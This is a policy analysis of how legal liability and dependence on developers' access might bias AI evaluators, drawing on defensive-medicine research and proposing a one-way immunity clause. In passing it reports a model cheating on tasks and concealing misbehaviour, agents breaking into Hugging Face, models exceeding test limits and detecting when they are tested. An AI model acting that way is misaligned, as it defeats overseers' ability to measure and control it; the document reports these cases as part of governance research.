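Reported rates of defensive medicine vary widely elsewhere. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* found that 60% of the specialists in a national sample practised it routinely, and cites figures of 46% for Australia and 75% for England, where the surveys covered only general practitioners. *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* reports rates from 6.7% to 99.8% across countries. Differences in law can hardly explain a range that wide, so much of it probably comes from how the surveys defined the term and whom they asked. The Ethiopian paper also cites a review of European research,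 which counted doctors as defensive if they feared dissatisfied patients, bad publicity or overlooking a severe illness. It describes European doctors as not financially liable for malpractice, so some of this behaviour would presumably continue if nobody could sue.

### Heart patients in states that limited liability

Spending records are better evidence because they show what doctors did. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used data on all elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Many states changed their liability laws between 1985 and 1990, so the researchers could compare spending under different rules. According to a later chapter from the Hoover Institution, they included both heart attacks and a less severe form of the same illness to check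 whether the reforms affected mild and severe cases differently.

Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages, lowered spending by 5 to 9% and had no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The extra treatment that liability had encouraged cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year, according to NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*.

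State reforms are an imperfect experiment, though. A cap lowers what a patient can win but leaves the doctor open to a suit, so it doesn't show how doctors would behave if patients couldn't sue at all. Some doctors may not know the law has changed. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, says doctors' understanding of the law tends to be incomplete and doesn't track their actual exposure. A state that passes a cap may also differ from its neighbours in other ways that affect spending.

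### Military patients who could not sue

The US Military Health System comes much closer to that. Active-duty patients can't sue over care from military doctors on a base, but their dependents can, and so can retirees. Any military patient can sue over care at a civilian hospital under contract.

| Patient | Care on base | Care at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
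| Dependents and retirees | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to isolate the effect of immunity. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used dependents and retirees, who can sue in both places, to correct for any other differences between base and civilian hospitals. For example, if treatment on base cost 12% less for active-duty patients and 7% less for dependents and retirees, the 5-point difference could be attributed to immunity. The 12 and the 7 are invented, but the 5 is roughly what the study found.

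The researchers also used the closure of several base hospitals, which sent active-duty patients to civilian hospitals where they gained the right to sue. The patients didn't choose these moves, and lawsuits presumably had little to do with which hospitals closed, so an estimate based on the closures is less likely to reflect differences between patients who seek care on base and those who go elsewhere.

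The study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 but analysed only hospital inpatients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that, with either method, patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care. They had 22% less diagnostic testing, so the possibility of a suit raised testing by about 28% (1 / 0.78). The researchers found no evidence of more deaths or readmissions, though they did not consider that conclusive. LaPointe's *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* reports that the effect was stronger in states without caps on damages for pain and suffering. This is as expected if lawsuits were the cause, because immunity removes a bigger risk in those states.

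The published paper calls its evidence "suggestive". One reason for caution is that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on salary, so they may gain less from ordering tests. Another is that active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Base doctors also treat dependents who can sue, and if habits from those cases carry over to active-duty patients, the true effect is larger than 5%.

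### The gap between the surveys and the spending

The figures of nine in ten doctors and 5% of spending are compatible. The survey counts doctors who ever practise defensively, while the spending data measure how much defensive practice changes spending. If nearly every doctor ordered slightly too many tests, both figures would be about what they are.

The military study is harder to reconcile with some political claims. Tom Price, a former US health secretary, said defensive medicine accounted for as much as 26% of health spending, according to LaPointe. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2009 that an aggressive package of liability reforms would save only 0.3%, though defensive medicine could cost more than one package would save. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* (2018), Gruber called the effect on health spending real but limited, because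 it was only 5% even when patients couldn't sue at all.

### Whether liability makes care better

More tests might be worth paying for if they caught more disease. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors who face a greater threat of being sued give better care. Some studies appear in more than one row below because they measured several outcomes.

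| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability | Limited or partial evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. It covers the quality of care rather than the quantity, so it doesn't contradict the military study. Together they suggest that doctors who fear lawsuits provide more care without much improvement in its quality.

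The JAMA editorial accompanying the review objected that the review pooled subtle changes in state law with other measures of risk, such as claims and premiums. If doctors barely notice a legal change, a study of that change will find no effect even if fear of lawsuits matters a great deal. The objection is fair, but the military study has less of this weakness, and it also found no measurable harm from immunity.

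Liability for missed crossings might lead AI evaluators to run more tests and write longer reports without making their findings more accurate. Extra tests may help evaluators more than doctors, though, because American doctors already test so much that one more scan may reveal little, while an evaluator with four days has probably left useful tests undone.

### Why a damages cap can increase risky treatment

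Limiting doctors' liability can lead to more caesarean sections, the opposite of what reformers expect. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) examined millions of births between 1989 and 2001, a period when 25 US states changed their liability laws, and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more caesareans and more complications of labour. Many people had blamed fear of lawsuits for the rise in the US caesarean rate from about 20% of births in the 1980s to 30% in 2004, but if they were right, the caps should have reduced the number of operations.

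Doctors earn roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, and the operation can take less of their time. But it also carries risks, such as infection, so in borderline cases the threat of a suit may be what stops a doctor from operating, and a cap weakens that threat.

A different reform, to the rule of joint and several liability, reduced caesareans. That rule lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, even one who was only slightly to blame. The reform limited this to defendants who were at least 50% responsible. This tied doctors' liability more closely to their own mistakes, which gave them more reason to be careful. The published version, *First Do No Harm* (2008), also reports that the two reforms had opposite effects.

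The timing makes the result more convincing. A new cap applies only to later cases, so doctors have no reason to change their behavior before it starts. But when a court strikes down a cap, the old rule returns even for cases that began while the cap was in force, so a doctor who expects the ruling should react early. Currie and MacLeod found effects before caps ended but none before they began. This counts against the claim that doctors don't keep track of the law, though their insurers and lawyers may do it for them.

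An evaluator's income can favour one decision, as the caesarean fee does. If clearing models brings repeat business, the threat of suits from victims may be one of the few financial reasons not to clear a doubtful model. A cap on damages for both kinds of error would weaken that restraint, even though it would look neutral.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found evidence suggesting that doctors respond more when the law changes the clinical standard they must meet than when it caps damages. If so, the content of the standard matters a lot. Frakes and Gruber warned that guidelines based on prevailing practice, which already includes defensive medicine, could push doctors who currently do less to do more.

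### How much of an evaluator's behaviour lawsuits could explain

A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would have no reason to order a test for a patient who couldn't sue. With M at zero, F / (F + M) is 100% for any positive F, so only certainty of disease would justify a test. Yet military doctors still ordered 78% as many tests for these patients as for those who could sue. Training, habit and concern for the patient evidently account for most testing. The invented evaluator with a 91% cut-off, who cares only about lawsuits, is therefore a poor guide to how much lawsuit risk would influence a real one.

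The military figure of 22% is probably more relevant to AI evaluation than the one for total spending. Diagnosis, like deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, is a judgment about what the evidence shows, whereas total spending includes treatment that any doctor would give. But a 22% effect would explain only some of an evaluator's reluctance to declare a crossing.

Evaluators could react more strongly than doctors because a lawsuit could ruin an evaluator. Currie and MacLeod note that claims seldom exceed a doctor's insurance, and that premiums depend on doctors' specialty and area, not their own record. Doctors dread suits anyway because of the time, the distress and the damage to their reputation. A federal database that hospitals can search records any payment made to settle a malpractice claim against them. This suggests that the chance of a suit matters more to doctors than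 the size of the award, and that insurance alone would not remove an evaluator's fear.

### Work that doctors and evaluators turn down

The spending studies have a large gap because they measure only the care that patients received. A surgeon's refusal to treat a difficult patient doesn't appear in that patient's hospital bill. Evidence on avoidance comes mainly from doctors themselves. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of a Malpractice Crisis on Specialist Supply and Patient Access* (2004) reports that the Pennsylvania specialists' answers showed the threat of liability was making them less willing to perform high-risk procedures. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine* reports that some neurosurgeons in the state stopped operating inside the skull and did only elective spine surgery.

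Avoidance isn't always bad. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* says that one purpose of malpractice law is to deter doctors from practising beyond their expertise. An evaluator that knows little biology should likewise decline to judge whether a model can help make a pathogen. Avoidance does harm when the people best able to do the work refuse it.

AI evaluators can refuse work more easily than most doctors can. No organisation is currently required to evaluate any particular model. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so a handful of refusals could leave a developer with no qualified evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that liability may cause auditors to "rationally decline" the highest-risk systems, where an independent assessment is most valuable. An organisation with almost no assets has the least to lose from a suit, so it may be the one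 that accepts the work, even if it is the least able to do it.

Avoidance may therefore do more damage than biased findings, although the evidence for avoidance is weaker. Anyone checking for a chilling effect should count the evaluations that organisations declined or narrowed, as well as their findings.

The table compares the four professions. In the first three, most legal risk comes from giving too little warning. The entries for AI evaluation are predictions.

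| | Likely plaintiff | Error that draws suits | Direction of the bias | Size of the bias | When the truth is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Investors | No warning before a bankruptcy | Towards warning | Warnings fell after legal changes made suits harder; no single reliable figure | Usually within a year or two |
| Credit rating | Investors; the SEC can also impose penalties | A high rating before a default | Towards low ratings | Odds of a false warning 1.84 times as high after Dodd-Frank; later studies disagree | On default, which may take years |
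| Medicine | Patients and their families | A missed diagnosis or an injury from treatment | Usually towards more tests; also towards avoiding risky work | Immunity cut inpatient care by about 5% and diagnostic testing by 22%; avoidance not reliably measured | Days to years; claims take six years on average to settle |
| AI evaluation | The developer; victims after a disaster | A false alarm, or a correct declaration that the developer disputes | Towards clearing, an inconclusive report or declining the work | Unknown | Possibly never |

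## Separating fear of lawsuits from fear of losing access

An evaluator may hesitate to declare a threshold crossed because it fears a lawsuit, because it fears the developer won't let it test the next model, because it doesn't know whether this model has crossed, or because nobody asked it to declare anything. Immunity would remove only the fear of a lawsuit, so a legislator needs to know how much each reason matters. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for the lack of any duty to declare and weakest for fear of lawsuits.

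### What evaluators say they fear

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they must watch what they say "because we want them to let us back in". She didn't mention lawsuits. Her account is second-hand and she named no evaluator, so it doesn't show how common the fear of losing access is or whether it has changed a report.

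NPR quotes METR's disclosure that working with unreleased models, and using developers' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that some people on the project had close personal relationships with developers' staff.

The September 2026 letter on embedding evaluators, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses both fears. Its signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, ask for "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" and for funding that would continue after an unflattering finding. People in the field evidently think a lawsuit is possible, but the letter doesn't cite one.

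An earlier letter, from 2024, was about researchers who test public models without the developer's approval. They feared account bans as well as legal trouble, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell’AI* adds that the risk of losing an account can deter researchers even without a legal threat, because they need the account for other work.

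### Why a developer would rarely need to sue

To sue an evaluator, a developer needs a legal claim and has to put up with years of publicity. It may also have to hand over internal documents about the model that the evaluator has just called dangerous. A developer doesn't need a legal claim to stop working with an evaluator, since no law currently requires it to invite the evaluator back. It can end access after a correct declaration as easily as after a false alarm, so lost access is part of the cost C in the earlier formula.

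Evaluators have little leverage with AI companies. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

How much an evaluator fears losing a developer's money depends on how it is funded. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It takes no fees from developers, so none of them can bankrupt it by leaving, but it still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. With the new funding, METR can afford a legal defence, but it also has more for a plaintiff to win.

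Other evaluators have more money at stake. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, NPR reports, so an unwelcome finding could cost it more than the evaluation fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that after an unfavourable report, an auditor would ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

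Fear of losing funding doesn't always favour clearing a model, because donors can have their own influence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluators grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. If those donors have any influence, it could well be towards declaring a threshold crossed, since they gave the money because they were worried about those risks.

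### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

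OpenAI disputes this. It said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI hasn't published the investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

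Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they may have made it harder for evaluators to get information from employees. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An evaluator can lose much of its access if employees stop talking to it, even if it keeps its passwords and desk.

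Nobody sued an evaluator over this. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Breach of confidentiality is also the claim a developer would be most likely to win against an evaluator, so the incident may have increased both the fear of lawsuits and the fear of losing access.

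Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, which was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with it on 16 November. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that fear of losing access explains evaluators' reluctance, although dropping METR then would have looked very bad.

### What the contracts allow

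Contracts between developers and evaluators are rarely public, as Brundage and colleagues note, but OpenAI published excerpts from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under one excerpt, an evaluator may publish its work only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the results.

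The same excerpt treats anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. If an evaluator declares that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold and OpenAI responds by not releasing it, the finding stays confidential, and publishing it without permission would breach the contract even if the finding were correct. If the evaluator instead finds that the model has not crossed the threshold and OpenAI releases it, that restriction ends, though the evaluator still needs written approval to publish. Intentionally or not, the contract therefore makes it harder to publish a finding that a model has crossed a threshold than a finding that it has not.

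Another excerpt lets the recipient disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as the recipient tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If a statute required evaluators to report threshold crossings to a regulator, an evaluator with this clause could comply without breaking its contract.

None of the excerpts caps the evaluator's liability or gives it an indemnity, which is a promise to pay its costs if someone else sues. The clauses OpenAI chose to publish cover publication and confidentiality, so the full agreements may contain a cap or an indemnity.

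OpenAI also controls how it presents outside findings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that it includes excerpts agreed with the evaluator but has the final say on the content (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

Anthropic's October 2026 terms for METR are much more generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only narrow kinds of material, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic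 removed and whether METR considers the removal justified. Neither account mentions a liability cap, an indemnity or a guarantee of access to future models.

METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, is meant to protect evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes its requirement that the developer have no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and its question about whether any staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. He objects that these provisions miss people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. In METR's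 November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still, correctly, "No".

Bak-Coleman, a hostile critic, regards these evaluations as captured by the industry. But his point that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators matches what METR discloses about its own incentives. Evaluators who might want a job at the developer also have a reason to please it, which neither legal immunity nor guaranteed access would remove.

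### How published reports word their conclusions

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol contains most of the caution a defence lawyer might recommend. METR disclaims its headline measurements, phrases its verdict as a belief, addresses only OpenAI's Critical threshold, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Each of these choices could be defensive, but each also has an innocent explanation.

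The uncertainty about the measurements looks genuine. METR couldn't solve the problem by discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, because that left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also says that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator that only wanted to protect its all-clear could have published the 11-hour time horizon from its standard method and left out the estimate of over 270 hours.

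The verdict that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research is easier to question, because it rested partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That inference works for models that stay on the trend, but it could also clear a model that had jumped ahead, which is the kind a threshold test most needs to catch. METR also gave no probability, so a reader can't tell whether it put the chance of a crossing at 1% or 20%, or whether it was confident in the verdict or afraid to declare a crossing.

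The post is also fairly favorable to OpenAI. METR had seen Sol cheat, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested it would also catch worse tendencies. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems. This is a reasonable technical point, but only the developer can grant that access.

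METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a narrower scope. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether Anthropic had made a good case that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* assesses the claims in an Anthropic report from February 2026, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

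A narrow question can still lead to a finding against the developer. A finding that the developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion requires much less proof than a finding that the model has crossed the threshold, and it would be harder for the developer to sue over. METR made this kind of finding against Anthropic in May 2026. Narrowing the question may sometimes be the only way a cautious evaluator can publish bad news.

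A developer can say "cannot rule out" and still make a decision. When OpenAI used those words about Astra in August 2026, it tightened security at once. Anyone checking reports for defensive wording should therefore look at what actions the wording triggers.

### Uncertainty and the lack of a mandate

Evaluators have good reasons for doubt unrelated to money or law. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to several interacting agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

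Honest doubt and fear of a lawsuit can both affect an evaluator's judgement, since the fear has most influence when the evidence is unclear. But doubt alone should produce errors in both directions, so it would not explain mistakes that nearly always favoured the developer unless the tests themselves tended to underestimate models.

Evaluators have no formal role in declaring thresholds crossed, so there is hardly any pattern to examine so far. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as providing "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. OpenAI made the AI Self-Improvement ruling for Sol itself and didn't need METR's agreement.

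*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier passage in which METR described its work with developers as informal pilots and wrote that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. METR has since gained formal terms, but no authority over thresholds.

Evaluators would declare few thresholds crossed even if they feared nothing, so the small number of declarations is almost no evidence that fear of lawsuits deters them. An evaluator can currently volunteer a verdict, as METR did on Sol, but it can also stay silent without anyone noticing. Once a law requires a verdict, the evaluator can no longer stay silent, and fear of a lawsuit could matter much more than it does now.

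### Unwelcome findings that evaluators published

METR's August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is the clearest counterexample to the idea that evaluators protect developers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and METR took no payment for the assessment. Korbak credited it with revealing the scale of the incident, and OpenAI kept working with METR afterwards. However, the attack was already public, so METR had to explain an event rather than make a close call about a capability. A soft report might have hurt METR's reputation more than a harsh one would have hurt its access.

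OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents partly to the configurations and controls used in the testing, so the partners had reported something that could embarrass them as well as OpenAI.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is harder to classify. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive had called for a slower pace. That is awkward for Anthropic's safety message, but the company was preparing to go public, and investors may like fast progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his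 own. He also wrote, "We redacted a lot".

These cases show that evaluators sometimes publish bad news, but not how often, because readers never see findings that a developer blocked or an evaluator decided not to write down.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The obvious test is to compare evaluators who have legal protection with those who don't, but the type of protection matters. If a developer promises not to sue over good-faith findings, declaring a threshold crossed carries less legal risk, so the evaluator should do it more readily. If the developer instead indemnifies the evaluator against claims by victims, missing a crossed threshold carries less legal risk, so the evaluator should be more willing to clear the model. A study that grouped both kinds of contract together could find no effect even if fear of lawsuits were strong, because the two effects could cancel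 out.

Private evaluators can also be compared with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with OpenAI. A lawsuit is much less likely to bankrupt AISI than a small nonprofit, but like private evaluators, AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models. If AISI and a private evaluator had the same evidence on the same model and AISI were consistently blunter, the private evaluator's caution would probably have something to do with money, whether legal costs or fees. If both were equally cautious, access or honest uncertainty would be a better explanation. Politics complicates the comparison, since a government may have its own reasons to please or criticise a developer.

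| Comparison | If evaluators fear lawsuits | If evaluators fear losing access | If they are only uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a developer's promise not to sue | More declarations with the promise | Little difference | No difference |
| With and without guaranteed access to the next models | Little difference | More declarations with the guarantee | No difference |
| AISI and a private evaluator, same model and evidence | AISI is blunter | Both are cautious | Similar conclusions |
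| Probability recorded privately and the published wording | The published version is milder | The published version is milder | The two match |

The last comparison would separate honest uncertainty from fear of lawsuits or of losing access. Before the developer sees a draft, the evaluator would give a neutral third party its estimate of the probability that the threshold has been crossed. If the evaluator submitted 70% and then published "inconclusive", something other than uncertainty would have changed the report. The estimate would need legal protection, or evaluators might misstate it in case a plaintiff's lawyers obtained it.

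Researchers could start a rougher test now using Anthropic's tiers. If SecureBio moved from the lowest tier to the middle one, it would no longer need permission to publish, and researchers could compare its reports from before and after the move. But SecureBio would also receive more information, so its reports might become blunter only because it had better evidence.

In a field this small, it would take too long to compare how often evaluators with and without protection from lawsuits declare a crossing. If unprotected evaluators did so in 10% of evaluations and protected ones in 20%, researchers would need about 200 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would be quicker to give evaluation staff the same invented case file and randomly vary two terms of the contract: whether the developer has promised not to sue,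 and whether it has guaranteed access to its next model. Each person would give a probability that the threshold had been crossed and a verdict. Responses to an invented case are weaker evidence than decisions in real ones, but this design would measure the two fears separately and wouldn't require any developer's permission.

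## Drafting one-way immunity for declaring a crossing

One-way immunity protects an evaluator from being sued for declaring in good faith that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not for declaring that it hasn't. In the cut-off formula F / (F + M), the immunity lowers F, the exposure from a false alarm, without changing M, the exposure from a missed crossing.

American law already protects people who raise other kinds of alarm. Every state gives immunity to people who report suspected child abuse, and federal child-protection grants have required it since 1974. A 1992 federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), protects banks that report suspicious activity in a customer's account to the government. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects hospital committees that discipline dangerous doctors, because some of those doctors had been suing their colleagues under antitrust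 law. These laws are worded differently, and some of the differences matter a great deal for drafting a clause for evaluators.

### Who is covered, and for which statements

The bank statute covers an institution and its directors, officers, employees and agents. A clause for evaluators should do the same, because a developer that can't sue the organisation might sue the researcher who signed the report. It should also cover subcontractors, since a large auditing firm may hire a specialist for the biology tests. It should cover unpaid evaluators too, because otherwise it could exclude METR, which takes no fee. It should probably exclude anyone with a financial stake in a rival developer, because they could use a false alarm to delay a competitor.

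Immunity should attach to each statement rather than to the whole report. An evaluator might report that a model has reached a developer's High level but not the Critical level above it. If declaring the High crossing protected the entire report, a cautious evaluator could declare it partly to gain immunity for the more dangerous statement that the model is below Critical.

An inconclusive finding is harder to classify because its effect depends on the law. If the law requires safeguards until someone resolves the doubt, the finding delays the model and gives the developer a reason to sue, so it needs protection. If the developer may release the model anyway, the finding has the same effect as an all-clear and should get no protection. The same test applies to narrower criticism. METR's conclusion in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence didn't support its claim of very low risk deserves protection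 because it gave Anthropic a reason to hold back.

All three existing laws mainly protect people who raise an alarm privately, with a child-protection agency, the government or a hospital committee. None was written for someone who publishes the alarm, as METR often does. A drafter could give the strongest protection to a report sent to a regulator, and extend immunity to a published version only if it omits the developer's trade secrets.

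### How honest the evaluator has to be

California gives absolute immunity to teachers, doctors and others whom the law requires to report child abuse. Its courts have applied it even when the parents claimed that the report was careless or malicious. Members of the public who report voluntarily lose their protection if they knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The bank statute doesn't mention good faith, and appeals courts disagree about whether to require it. The Eleventh Circuit required a good-faith suspicion in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), but the Second Circuit refused to in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999).

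The hospital law is stricter. A committee must have reasonably believed it was improving care, made a reasonable effort to get the facts, given the doctor a fair hearing, and reasonably believed the facts justified its decision. Courts presume it did all this, but the doctor can try to prove otherwise.

That gives a doctor plenty to litigate. In 1998 a Dallas hospital restricted the practice of a cardiologist, Lawrence Poliner, for a few weeks. He sued, and in 2004 a jury awarded him more than $360 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 2008 because the 1986 Act protected the hospital. Few AI evaluators would survive such a long lawsuit, even if they eventually won.

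Reasonableness would be an even worse test for evaluators, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough. Knowing falsehood would be a better test, because a developer could still sue an evaluator that invented its data but couldn't get to trial by hiring an expert to call the tests sloppy. A recklessness test, which falls between the two, would also allow suits against an evaluator that ignored obvious errors. But it resembles the actual-malice standard that large developers probably already have to meet in defamation suits, so it would give evaluators little extra protection in those suits.

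The clause should also protect an honest declaration made when the evaluator thinks a crossing is possible but unlikely. To prevent disputes over whether such a declaration qualifies, the clause can cover a report that a model "has crossed or may have crossed" a threshold.

### Ending a suit early

An immunity that takes four years to establish does little for an organisation with $5 million. Including the words "immune from suit" helps, because a defendant with immunity from suit can usually appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss the case. By contrast, several federal appeals courts have read the hospital law as protecting only against liability for damages, so a hospital that loses its early motion may have to go through a trial before it can appeal.

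The clause should also halt discovery until the court has ruled on the immunity, since discovery accounts for much of the expense. To lift the halt, the developer should have to point to specific facts showing that the evaluator knew its report was false, rather than just allege it. The developer will often have such facts, because it will usually have its own copy of the test results.

Fee recovery rules determine who pays the legal costs of a failed suit. Under the 1986 Act, a doctor who loses pays the hospital's legal fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. California's child abuse reporting law is more generous in one way, because the state itself will reimburse up to $50,000 in legal fees for a reporter who defeats a suit. For evaluators, a simpler rule would make a losing developer pay the evaluator's fees in every case, since a company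 that can fund a frontier model can afford them.

### Contracts and retaliation

Developers usually write the contracts, so if a contract could waive the immunity, they would require evaluators to waive it. Congress addressed this problem for banks in 2001 by making their safe harbour expressly override "any contract or other legally enforceable agreement", including arbitration agreements. A bank can therefore report a customer even if it promised confidentiality.

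An evaluator needs the same protection because breach of confidentiality is the developer's strongest claim against it. With a bank-style override, the evaluator could send its finding to the regulator even if its contract made the finding confidential. The developer could still sue if the evaluator published source code or model weights, since reporting a crossing doesn't require disclosing them.

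Retaliation is harder to forbid. California bars employers from punishing staff for reporting child abuse, but an evaluator isn't an employee, and a developer can always find a respectable reason for hiring someone else next time. A clause could presume retaliation if the developer cut off the evaluator's access within, say, a year of a declaration, and require the developer to prove another reason. That would deter the most obvious cases, but not subtler ones such as giving the evaluator its next model two days late.

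A clause built on these choices might read as follows:

> (1) An evaluator that reports that a model has or may have crossed a capability threshold is immune from suit for that report, unless it knew the report was false. (2) The immunity extends to the evaluator's staff and subcontractors. (3) No contract may waive the immunity or forbid a report to the regulator. (4) The immunity does not cover publishing a developer's trade secrets. (5) The court must halt discovery until it rules on the immunity, and must order an unsuccessful plaintiff to pay the evaluator's legal costs. (6) A developer may not end or reduce an evaluator's access because of such a report. (7) This section does not apply to a report that a model has not crossed a threshold.

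A state could pass most of this, but it couldn't block federal claims such as antitrust. Only Congress could do that.

### What happened to child abuse reports

One objection is that evaluators with no fear of lawsuits would declare too many crossings. Child protection seems to support this. The American Humane Association counted about 670,000 children reported to the authorities in 1976. In 2022, according to the US Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2022*, agencies received about 4.3 million reports concerning 7.5 million children and screened out about half of the reports without a full response. About 3.1 million children received an investigation or an alternative response, and agencies identified about 559,000 of them (18%) as victims.

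The other 82% of reports didn't lead to a confirmed case, but they weren't all false alarms. Some abuse leaves too little evidence to confirm, and in many places a family that gets an alternative response gets no official finding at all.

This can't be attributed to immunity alone, because almost every state also punishes professionals who fail to report, usually with a misdemeanour charge. Some also let the child sue. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit against a doctor who had allegedly failed to recognise and report a battered child. States mostly adopted the duty to report, the penalty and the immunity together, so their effects can't be separated in the national figures.

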